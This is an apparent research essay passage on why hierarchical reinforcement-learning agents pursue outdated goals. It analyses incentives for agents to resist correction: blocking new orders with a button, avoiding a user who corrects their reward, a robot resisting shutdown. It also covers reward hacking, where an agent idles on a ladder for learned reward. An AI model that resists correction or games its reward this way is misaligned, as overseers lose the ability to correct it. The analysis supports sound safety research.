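*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) offers some support for this reply. It treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment, much as a bed is for sleeping on although wood is not. A complex artefact can have different ends at different levels, and these can agree, conflict or partly overlap, so the key can be an end for the worker and a means for the agent without contradiction. But on Fourie's account, no level of the system has ends by its own nature, in the way that growth is an end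 for an oak, which makes it harder to say that the agent values the key for its own sake in any deeper sense.

Even if we treat the whole agent as the subject, not every useless trip is a case of valuing. If the manager has not noticed the open door, the agent has a false belief and still treats the key as a means. If the manager has changed the order and the worker ignores it, one part of the agent rates leaving at 9.5 while another walks east, which is closer to a slip or an inner conflict than to a change in what the agent values.

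A means most clearly becomes an end when a manager sees the open door, knows that the key is useless for getting out, and still orders the worker to fetch it. The worker only obeys, so it is the manager, which learns from the task reward, that treats the means as an end. The reward itself may explain why.

### When a reward absorbs value

Marklund and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, define this kind of error mathematically. Let r be the true reward for each state and V* the state's value under the best policy. A faulty reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

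r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the agent earns its reward for being in a promising state, whether or not anything good follows.

In their three-state model, an agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, which is why the wait there is so long. From the instrumental state it can stay or move on to the terminal state and its large reward M. Suppose M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state. Its average true reward per step is

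ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 9.79

With the value of the common state set to 0, the rewards and values are as follows.

| State | True reward r | Value V* | Faulty reward r̂ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 979.4 | 97.0 |
| Terminal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.0 |

The instrumental state has a high value because the terminal state is one step away. Under the faulty reward, an agent earns an average of 10.7 per step if it keeps moving on and 97.0 if it stays in the instrumental state, so the best policy is to stay.

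With these numbers, any β above about 0.011 has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent does as badly as possible for any degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². At β = 0.1, this means ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since a much smaller β is enough with the numbers above.

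Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make slight conflation so harmful. First, some states give high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, other states have high value and are easy to visit often, but their own reward is well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and they leave a more general one to future work.

Learning a reward function from people's choices is one source of conflation. Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. If the learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, it can mistake the promise of that final position for reward earned in the clip. In the extreme case, where every comparison is between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β = 1.

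Marklund and colleagues see a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and others on *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to the key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward, whereas there was no limit on how long the agent could stay on the ladder.

The manager in the key example can make the same kind of error. While the door was locked, being in the east room with the key was worth 9.1. Suppose the manager's reward includes a bonus for picking up the key, equal to a share β of that value, and the bonus remains after the door opens. Fetching the key first is now worth 8.7 + 9.1β, while leaving at once is worth 9.5. If β is above about 0.088, the manager orders the trip even though it can observe that the door is open.

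The harm is limited to 0.8 because the agent earns the bonus only once. If it earned the bonus at every step while it held the key, each extra step in the east room would bring 9.1β − 0.1. This is positive for any β above about 0.011, so without a discount or a time limit the agent would have no reason to leave. Both harmful properties would then be present, since the agent can reach the exit only once but can hold the key indefinitely.

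It also matters when the designers built the value into the reward. If they recalculated the bonus after the door opened, the key would add nothing. The manager treats the key as an end only because part of the key's old value remains in the reward after the reason for that value has gone. Marklund and colleagues do not need this distinction, because the environment in their model never changes.

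Training can correct an outdated estimate of value, but not a flawed reward. The managers that searched the old place in Dayan and Hinton's maze had correct rewards, so each failed search improved their estimates. A manager whose reward includes a bonus for keys has no such error to correct, so more training would only make it better at fetching useless keys.

Rewarding a worker with the manager's advantage function, as in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is in principle less prone to this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a finding by Knox and others that the best policies stay the same when the optimal advantage function replaces the true reward. But in the experiments by Knox and others, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that function.

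### Ends as what an agent would protect

The remaining idea is that an agent values a goal if it would act to keep the goal from changing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) discusses an argument for this by Stephen Omohundro. An agent that wants the key can foresee that it will stop trying to get the key if its goal changes, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

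Protecting a goal does not prove that the goal is terminal. The coffee robot resists shutdown so that it can get the coffee, and a manager facing a locked door would protect the order "key" so that it can reach the exit. An agent with a terminal goal also might not protect it, because Omohundro's argument applies only to agents that consider how their own goals might change. We can still work out whether a worker's training gives it a reason to resist a new order.

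In Q-learning, the worker adjusts its estimate for each step towards a learning target, which is the reward for that step plus an estimate of what follows. If the manager changes the goal during the step, the designers can define "what follows" in several ways:

- **The return ends.** Nothing after the change counts, as if each order were a separate episode.
- **The return continues under the new goal.** The target uses the estimate max Q(s′, a′, exit).
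- **The return continues as if the old goal held.** The target uses the estimate max Q(s′, a′, key).

Suppose the worker is at the junction with the order "key", and the manager will change the order to "exit" after the worker's next step. A button at the junction blocks new orders until the worker has finished its errand, and pressing it takes one step. For now, we count only the reward up to the first goal the worker reaches. Pressing the button is then worth −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 under all three targets, because the worker walks to the key without interruption.

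| Learning target | Best value if the order changes | Value of pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| The return ends | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The return continues under the new goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The return continues as if the old goal held | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the return ends at the change, the worker takes the penalty for one step and loses the chance to earn the 1 for the key, so it has a strong reason to press the button. That reason depends on how the designers set the goal reward. HIRO's goal reward is minus the remaining distance, so it is never positive. With that reward and a return that ends at the change, one step east earns −3, while pressing the button and then walking to the key earns −10, so the worker would be better off if the manager cut its errand short.

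If the return continues under the new goal, the better option depends on which goal is easier to reach. In the example, the two options are equal. Letting the order change would be worth 0.3 if the exit were seven steps away, which would give the worker a reason to resist, and 0.7 if it were three steps away, which would give the worker a reason to welcome the new order. If the return also includes later errands, the value of pressing the button rises to 0.6, because the worker earns 0.5 by fetching the key and another 0.1 by then walking to the exit.

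This target can also make the open door relevant to the worker. If an open door reliably means that the order is about to change to "exit", stepping through it early is worth 0.5 and stepping east is worth 0.3, so the worker can learn to leave before the new order arrives. The earlier result, that an open door gives the worker no reason to abandon the key, relied on the order staying the same until the worker reached the key.

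If the worker learns as if the old goal held, the change of goal doesn't affect its estimates, so pressing the button only wastes a step.

In FeUdal Networks, the worker's return adds up goal rewards across successive goals, so it resembles the case in which the return continues under the new goal. That worker also receives task reward, which can give it a separate reason to accept a better goal. The workers in the two fully reward-blind systems, Director (Hafner and colleagues) and HIRO (Nachum and colleagues), learn as if the old goal still held. HIRO stores each of its worker's steps with a next goal carried forward from the old one.

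A small difference in how a worker treats its future actions can reverse this result. Suppose, as in Omohundro's argument, that it still judges the future by the old goal but correctly predicts that it will follow the new order. It then expects to walk out without the key, which is worth −0.5 by the old goal, while pressing the button is worth 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which the agent should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. An agent that accounts for its future change of goal does best by avoiding the user and gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes by, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This result holds only if the reward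 function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and rewards states of the world, not its own settings.

They also describe agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, intended goal. Such an agent has a reason to seek corrections, although it may ignore one it considers uninformative. Such a worker would treat "key" as a clue to what the manager wants. But a standard feudal worker has no goal beyond its current order, so it cannot learn from a new order that it misunderstood the old one.

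*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns 0. If the robot learns to treat these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay inside than its designers intended.

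Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. They prove that Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided the agent continues to explore enough. Q-learning's target uses the best next action, even if the interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method whose target uses the action the agent takes next, needs modification to have the same guarantee. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be modified to have it.

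Unlike an interruption, a new order changes the worker's reward as well as its actions. A worker that learns by Q-learning can therefore still have a reason to avoid a difficult order if its learning target uses the new goal. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, reach a similar conclusion for a broader class of interventions. Whether an agent learns to avoid them depends on the exact objective its algorithm optimises, not on whether the algorithm learns from its own current behaviour, as Sarsa does, or can learn from other behaviour, as Q-learning does.

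Training on goal reward therefore does not automatically give a worker a reason to protect its goal, and the training used in HIRO and Director gives their workers no such reason. A network can still behave unexpectedly in situations that were rare in training. But if a worker trained this way keeps heading for the key after the manager has sent "exit", the cause is more likely to be a leftover copy of the old order or a habit fixed in its weights than an attempt to protect the key as its goal.

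## Old goals held in the input or in memory

A worker that values nothing can still keep carrying out an old order if a copy of the order remains in the goal input, in the worker's memory or, for a language model, in the text it reads before each action. If the worker keeps heading for the key only because of that copy, removing the copy should make it stop, without any change to its weights.

### Goals on a schedule

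Many managers set goals at fixed intervals. Suppose the manager in the building, like Director's, sets a new goal every 8 steps, and the worker reaches the junction 4 steps after receiving its last goal. The next goal arrives just as the worker picks up the key, so the agent loses the full 0.8. If the worker instead reaches the junction 7 steps after its last goal, it takes only one step east before the manager can redirect it, and the agent loses 0.2 for the step out and the step back. The worker's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in loss comes only from the timing.

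Vezhnevets and colleagues produced this kind of persistence to see what the worker in FeUdal Networks had learned. They recorded the manager's goals during the submarine game *Seaquest*, picked one, and gave it to the worker for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. In a simulated water maze, they held random goals fixed for 200 steps, and the worker followed a different path for each. Someone who watched only the submarine might conclude that the worker valued being at the surface, when the experimenters had just kept its goal fixed.

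### Re-checking the goal at every step

The standard remedy comes from work on *options*. An option is a course of action with its own policy, a set of states where it can start, and a rule for when it ends. An agent normally follows an option to its end before it chooses another. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, showed that the agent can instead reconsider at every step. It interrupts option o in state s whenever

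Q(s, o) < V(s)

Here Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with the option, and V(s) is the value of choosing again under the agent's usual policy. Interruption provably never lowers the agent's expected return from any state, and raises it from every state that might lead to an interruption.

In the key example, with the door open, a manager that re-checks would compare these values of task reward:

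| Steps east of the junction | Continue to the key, then leave | Leave now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 4 (at the key) | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The manager gains by calling the worker back any time before it reaches the key, though the gain shrinks with each step. If the door is locked, leaving is impossible without the key, so the same check keeps the worker heading for the key. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended interruption to agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

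In this procedure, the worker responds to "key" and "exit" as before, and only the timing of its orders changes. If re-checking ends the useless trips, the old goal was being held in the input. If the worker keeps walking east after its input has changed to "exit", something other than the input must be directing it.

But re-checking can require more training for the manager. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes MAXQ, a method that splits the value of a task into contributions from its subtasks. An agent can recompute these values at every step and take the best action, even in the middle of a subtask. The higher levels normally need value estimates only for states where a subtask can start or end, but to re-evaluate at every step they need estimates for all states, which takes more exploration, computation and memory.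 In the building, a manager that has only made choices at the entrance and in the east room may have a poor estimate of what leaving is worth from the middle of the corridor.

There can also be a good reason to leave a goal in place. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, give the example of hitting a tennis ball. If the worker learns to reach its goals faster, the sequence of goals that used to bring the racket to the ball will bring it there too early. Their system, HiTS, therefore has the manager set both a goal and the number of steps in which to reach it. The worker gets a reward only if it is at the goal when the time runs out, and the manager receives a penalty for each goal it issues. The worker may observe only what it directly controls, such as its own body. Such a worker could not see that the door was open, so it could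 not abandon the key for that reason.

### Emergency termination

Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, added re-checking to HiTS. After every step, their manager works out which goal it would choose now. It reuses the random element from its original choice, so that a different answer reflects a change in the situation and not a fresh roll of the dice. They tested two rules for replacing the current goal:

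- **Value.** The manager switches if the new goal's estimated value exceeds the current goal's by more than half the usual spread of its estimates, measured as a running standard deviation.
- **Movement.** For each goal, the manager divides the remaining displacement by the remaining time to get a velocity. It switches if the difference between the two velocities is larger than the average of the two speeds.

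At the junction, the value rule compares 9.5 with 8.7, so the manager switches if the spread is below 1.6. For the movement rule, suppose the exit is five steps north and the manager allows five steps to reach it. Reaching the key then requires moving one step east per unit of time, and reaching the exit requires moving one step north. The difference between these velocities has length √2, or about 1.41, which is more than the average speed of 1, so the manager switches. This rule does not compare the values of the two goals, so it relies on the manager's policy to propose a good one.

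Bortkiewicz and colleagues also had to change how the manager discounts future rewards. Many hierarchical methods apply the discount once per goal. With a discount factor of 0.97, a future disaster counts at 97% of its full weight if the manager issues one goal before it, but at only 74% if it issues ten shorter ones. A manager that controls how long goals last could therefore reduce the disaster's weight by issuing more goals before it. Discounting by elapsed time removes that incentive.

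HiTS with emergency termination had a higher success rate than the original HiTS on four of seven simulated tasks: a task in which a ship has to pass a drawbridge, the same task with random opening times, a four-room maze for an ant-like robot, and a task with platforms that can freeze at random. The two systems did equally well at controlling a robot arm, and the paper reports no gain on the other two tasks. The original drawbridge and maze tasks have no random events, so termination must have helped there by ending plans that were going worse than expected.

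In the random drawbridge task, the bridge starts to open at step 400, 500 or 600. Many of the manager's interruptions came within 100 steps of that moment, which is a reasonable delay because a ship cannot pass until 63 steps after the bridge starts to move. Interruptions were more spread out in the random platform task, where a frozen platform is not always a reason to change the goal.

Both levels trained with termination switched on, so these results do not show that re-checking can repair a worker that has already finished training. The theorem by Sutton and colleagues covers that case, because it holds the options' policies fixed and changes only the point at which they end.

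Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a similar arrangement with language models. They froze the agent that does the work and trained a second agent, the supervisor, to watch it and intervene when a temporary subgoal displaces the overall task. In one example, the worker's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but it spends three more searches on the same film. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor improved performance by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 interventions per task, compared with 1.84 points for an untrained supervisor. Some of this improvement may come from hints rather than from replacing outdated subgoals, but it required no change to the worker's weights.

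### Ten goals added together

In FeUdal Networks, the manager can change its goal at every step, but the worker's input still contains old goals. The network adds up the last ten goals and passes the sum through a learned linear projection. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that this makes the manager's influence on the worker change smoothly.

We can work out how long an old goal lasts. Suppose the manager has been sending "east", switches to "north", and then keeps sending "north". Each goal has length 1, and the two directions are at right angles. After n new goals, the sum is

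(10 − n) × east + n × north

After n new goals, the summed direction's angle from east is arctan(n / (10 − n)), which reaches 45° at the fifth new goal and passes it at the sixth. If the worker always took the compass step closest to the summed direction, its first four steps after the switch would still be east, exactly enough to reach the key from the junction.

The worker's goal reward also covers the last ten steps, so it reflects old goals for a while. The table compares a worker that keeps going east with one that turns north at once, assuming that both had been walking east for at least ten steps and that the manager's internal representation works like a map.

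| Steps since the switch | Old goals in the sum | Angle of the sum from east | Goal reward for continuing east | Goal reward for turning north at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6° | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 8 | 14° | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 7 | 23° | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 34° | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 4 | 56° | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Turning north earns more at every step, so the reward does favour the new goal, but at first the difference is only 0.05.

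If the goal reverses completely, to "west", the sum is zero at the step when five new goals exactly cancel five old ones. The network computes its action probabilities by multiplying the projected sum by the worker's output, so a sum of zero makes every action equally likely, and the worker moves at random for that step.

These figures simplify the real system. The learned projection may weight some directions more than others, so the worker's behaviour may not change at exactly 45°. The paper's text also describes a sum of ten goals, but its formula adds eleven, the current goal and the ten before it. With eleven goals, the sum still passes 45° at the sixth new goal, but after a reversal the old and new goals never cancel exactly.

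In either version, the old goal soon leaves the input completely, so if the worker is still heading east twenty steps after the switch, the summed goals cannot be the reason.

In this design, the worker's memory is a recurrent network that receives processed observations and its own previous state, but not the goal. The goal enters only when the worker's output is turned into action probabilities, so the memory cannot copy it directly. The memory could still hold indirect evidence of the goal. For example, a worker that has just walked down the east corridor has a record of seeing that corridor. A recurrent worker that receives the goal along with its observations could store the goal directly and keep it for much longer.

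### How long a goal should last

Keeping a goal for several steps can be useful even when the steps are internal computations. *When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) adds a manager and a worker to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden state, without writing out its steps. The manager, a slow module, sets a direction. The worker, a fast module, receives that direction as part of its input for a fixed number of updates. An extra training term, with a weight of 0.05, rewards the worker for moving in that direction. The worker is not reward-blind, because it also trains on the task.

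Chadha trained the network on puzzles with coloured grids and varied how long each goal lasted. Lower loss means better predictions:

| How long each goal lasts | Training loss |
|---|---|
| No goals | 1.640 |
| 1 step | 1.674 |
| 2 steps | 1.638 |
| 3 steps | 1.544 |

Goals that changed at every step were worse than no goals. Goals that lasted three steps gave the best result, and the loss stayed at or below 1.590 for goals that lasted up to eight. Chadha concludes that a slightly outdated goal does less harm than a goal that keeps changing.

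The evidence for this is limited. In five repeat runs with three-step goals, the average loss was 1.595, so the 1.544 in the table was close to the best case. The worst run had a loss of 1.662, higher than the 1.640 without goals. Chadha repeated only the two best settings, so we do not know how much the other figures would vary. The study also used a small network and measured loss on its training data. On held-out puzzles, three-step goals lowered the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

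A further test showed that the worker responded to what the goals specified. With the weight on the extra training term doubled to 0.10 and goals that lasted four steps, learned goals raised the loss from 1.227 to 1.327, while random directions left it almost unchanged at 1.230. Chadha attributes the increase to the training term giving the learned goals too much weight, which pulled the worker away from the task. The test used one run per condition.

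### Old instructions in a language model's context

Before each action, a language-model agent reads its *context*, which contains the conversation and the agent's own earlier actions. A new instruction is normally added to the context without deleting the old ones, so the context serves as both input and memory. In the benchmarks below, a user or a log supplies the updates, much as a manager would.

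*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CICM, a benchmark that tests whether models use the latest version of a piece of information. In the simplest task, the model reads a text that assigns a value to a variable and changes it several times, then has to report the current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost perfect when the value never changed, even in equally long texts. Its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable.

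Larger models stayed accurate through more changes. After 64 old values, GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters made some errors, but they made none on equally long prompts without changes. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

Newer models often failed on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots in a warehouse, and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, though nine of its responses ran out of space before it gave an answer. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given only a snapshot of the final state.

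The snapshot test shows that the models could read the current state and understood the questions. Old information may not have caused all of their errors, though, because a snapshot also removes the need to follow 2,048 operations. The simpler tests isolate the effect of old values better because they compare texts of the same length with and without changes.

These comparisons show that the old value is held in the context. The weights are the same in both conditions, but the model stops giving the old answer once the old value is removed from the text. If training had fixed that answer in the weights, the model would have kept giving it. The weights still matter because they determine how the model chooses among the values it reads.

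To investigate that choice, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the current value from the model's internal state as it answered. Even when the models gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama, another open model. With randomly shuffled labels, the probabilities were between 3.2% and 6.4%. The models therefore still contained information about the update when they gave the wrong answer.

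They attribute many of these errors to *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context influences the next word. In their simplified model, the probability of choosing the current value c over k old values is

P(c) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_c/T) + e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

Each s is an attention score, and T sets how strongly differences in score affect the outcome. If all the scores are equal, P(c) is 1/(k + 1), so with four old values the current one has a probability of 20%. If only the old scores are equal, the current value's score must be T × ln k higher than theirs for it to be as likely as all the old values together. That is about 1.4T for four old values and 4.2T for 64.

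The same formula could describe an agent whose context contains four orders to fetch the key and one later order to leave. If each order receives the same score, the agent picks "key" 80% of the time. It would go to the key because the word appears more often, even if training had not made the key valuable.

Repeating an old value close to the question had a large effect on Qwen, which then gave an old value between 75.5% and 94.5% of the time. Some of these answers may reflect a reasonable reading of the text, since people can return to an earlier preference. But when the repeated mention explicitly described the value as historical, Qwen still gave an old value 25.5% of the time.

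Guo and colleagues also changed the attention scores directly, raising them for the current value and lowering them for old ones. Adjusting the scores separately for each input raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6% and Mistral-7B's from 5.4% to 81.4%, with no change to the weights. A fixed adjustment barely helped Qwen2.5-14B, which went from 40.5% to 41.7%. The method needs a separate program to identify the current value beforehand, so it is more useful for testing the cause than as a general remedy.

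Much of this benchmark concerns facts, such as which slot holds a parcel. A model that reports a parcel's old slot has no evident reason to want the parcel there. Because models make the same kind of error with plain facts, an agent following an old instruction is weak evidence that it values the instruction's goal.

### When users change their minds

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to goals more directly. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns automatically graded tasks, such as programming and database queries, into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

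Eight models attempted 125 tasks. They earned full credit on 58% to 64% of tasks when the user stated the final request in a single message, but on only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes to the request.

Longer conversations might have caused that drop, so Zhang and colleagues added a control with the same number of turns. The user gave the final requirements at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the requirements changed. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, though it matters for some tasks. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 in both the control and the changing conversations.

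Another experiment kept the whole conversation and added an exact statement of the final requirements just before the answer. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 without the statement and 0.549 with it, so the statement closed less than half of the gap to 0.778. This suggests that stating the current goal is not enough if the old conversation is still present.

Old instructions can also persist through plans made to follow them. If a user asks for a program in one language and then switches to another, the model's plan for the first language may remain in the context. Deleting the original request would not remove that plan. This may partly explain why shortening the conversation did little in the same study. A rolling summary scored 0.354 and another compression method 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the full conversation. A system that tracked the current requirements and discarded conclusions based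 on old ones scored 0.467.

Some errors in these conversations are not returns to an old goal. Zhang and colleagues found that models often correctly left out requirements that had been withdrawn. In tasks that required calls to software functions, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field. The drop in score therefore reflects all the errors caused by changing the instructions, and only some of these come from persistence of the old goal.

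Qwen3.5-122B was also tested on 100 tasks that required it to act in simulated services such as delivery. Its average partial-credit score was 0.697 with a clean request and 0.594 when the request changed. Restating the final request raised the score to 0.720, which removed the gap. The model earned full credit on 19% of tasks in all three conditions.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had already started to act, using InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on simulated websites. The user sends a new message that adds, corrects or withdraws part of the request, by default 60% of the way through the agent's original course of action. When the message corrected a mistake, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks within 15 further actions. Most models completed almost none of these tasks without the message, so Opus 4.5 was able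 to act on a new instruction.

These results do not show how much the old instruction lowered the agents' performance, because the comparison runs never received the correction and no run received the complete request from the start. An agent that failed after an update might have failed on the task anyway.

One example shows how an old goal can persist outside the agent. A user asks for the difference between walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it reports times for the wrong journey because the map's "From" field still contains the old starting point, which would remain there even if the agent's context were cleared.

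## Goals fixed in the worker's weights

If the worker still walks east toward the key after the manager has sent "exit", and no copy of "key" remains in its input or memory, the cause is probably in its weights. In that case, neither clearing its memory nor sending it orders more often would stop it. Training can produce such a worker when the order is predictable from the situation, as in a room where nearly every order is "key".

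### The price of ignoring an order

Information theory can measure how much the order adds. Let s be the situation, g the order and a the worker's action. The entropy H(g | s) is the uncertainty about the order, in bits, for an observer who sees the situation. It is 0 if the situation settles the order, and 1 if two orders are equally likely. H(g | s, a) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also sees the action. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

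I(a; g | s) = H(g | s) − H(g | s, a) ≤ H(g | s)

It measures how strongly the action depends on the order in a given situation. The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robots that should follow written instructions often ignore them.

For a worker that learns by imitation, the same quantity is the price of ignoring the order. Training pushes such a worker to give high probability to the actions that demonstrators took. Its lowest possible average loss is H(a | s, g) if it uses the order and H(a | s) if it does not. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gap between the two is

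H(a | s) − H(a | s, g) = I(a; g | s)

This gap can't exceed H(g | s). If the situation nearly determines the order, ignoring the order costs almost nothing.

Suppose the door is open, and 95% of the orders at the junction are "key" while 5% are "exit". Then

H(g | s) = 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits

If demonstrators always step east for "key" and through the door for "exit", the action reveals the order, so a worker that ignores orders incurs the full loss of 0.286 bits at the junction. If the two orders were equally common, the loss would be 1 bit.

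A worker that learns from goal reward has a similarly weak incentive to read its orders. Suppose it always fetches the key and then leaves. On a "key" order it earns the usual 0.6. On an "exit" order it takes 13 steps to get out instead of five, so it earns −0.3 instead of 0.5. This loss of 0.8 occurs on only one errand in twenty.

| Share of "key" orders | H(g \| s) in bits | Average goal reward lost by always fetching the key |
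|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.040 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 95% the loss is small but not zero, so the best possible worker still reads its orders. The bound only limits how much training can favour obedience. Whether a network learns from such a weak signal also depends on how hard the order is to use, and on whether the network has already learned what "exit" means from errands in other rooms.

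The corridor is a worse place to change an order than the junction. Suppose orders never change partway through a training errand. Demonstrators with the order "exit" then go straight through the door, so every recording of someone in the east corridor without the key carries the order "key". There H(g | s) is 0, and an imitator loses no accuracy by ignoring the order. But a manager that notices the open door late would send "exit" when the worker is already in the corridor. An imitator might obey that order at the junction and ignore it two steps later. A worker that learns by trial and error has some protection, because it will sometimes stray into the corridor while its order is "exit" and learn from the result.

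### A worker that has to respond to its goal

Many networks can ignore a goal by setting the weights on the goal input to zero. The worker in FeUdal Networks cannot do this so easily. It chooses actions as follows:

w = φ(G), π = softmax(U w)

G is the sum of the manager's recent goals, and φ is a learned linear projection. The worker uses its observations to compute U, a matrix with one row per action. The product U w gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

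Vezhnevets and colleagues gave φ no bias term (a constant that a network layer adds regardless of its input). A bias would let φ learn to produce the same vector for every goal, in which case the manager's goals would not affect the worker's actions. Omitting the bias also means that φ(−G) = −φ(G).

U does not depend on the current goal, so at a given state and history it is fixed. Reversing the pooled goal therefore reverses the sign of every score. The odds of action a over action b depend only on the difference between their scores, so these odds turn into their reciprocal:

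π(a | −G) / π(b | −G) = π(b | G) / π(a | G)

Reversing the goal reverses the worker's ranking of its actions. If it steps east with probability 60%, north 20%, south 15% and west 5%, then under the reversed goal it steps east 5% of the time, north 15%, south 20% and west 60%. The only exception is a worker whose scores are all equal, which moves at random under both goals. Lopsided training, however extreme, cannot make the worker prefer east under both a goal and its opposite.

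Unlike a reversal, some changes to the manager's goal have no effect on the worker, so Vezhnevets and colleagues' conclusion that the goal always influences the policy is a little too strong. The projection compresses each goal into 16 numbers, far fewer than the goal contains, so it has to send many directions to zero. If a new goal differs from the old one only in those directions, the worker behaves exactly as before.

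A manager that always sends similar goals can also produce fixed behaviour. If G always stays close to some goal G₀, then φ(G) is nearly constant and serves as the missing bias. The scores stay close to U φ(G₀), which varies only with what the worker observes, as in an ordinary policy with a single goal. Training can then shape the scores until the worker walks to the key from anywhere.

Such a worker has also learned nothing about other goals. In plain gradient descent, each change to the weights of φ is proportional to the goal that was in the input at the time, so φ maps a goal at right angles to all the earlier ones just as it did before training. If the manager now sends a goal with a component of 0.8 in the old direction and 0.6 in a new one, the worker's scores are 0.8 times the old scores plus 0.6 times arbitrary ones. If the arbitrary scores are small, the worker still heads for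 the key, with slightly weaker preferences. An observer would see it ignore the new goal, although it would turn round at once if the old goal were reversed. The manager in FeUdal Networks occasionally sends a random goal to encourage exploration, which makes such a narrow training history less likely.

### Robots that follow written commands

The best evidence on lopsided training comes from robotics. A vision-language-action policy is a network that takes camera images and a written command and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations.

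Like feudal workers, these policies receive commands and never see a task reward, but they have no goal reward either. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which only raises the probability of the demonstrated action given the image and the command. A feudal worker that fetches the key when its order is "exit" gets less reward, while a policy that learns only from recordings never disobeys during training, so it never experiences the consequences. The paper also points out that one command covers an entire recording, while the image changes with every frame. These robot policies are therefore good evidence of how a command can lose its influence, but weaker evidence of how often that happens to workers trained on reward.

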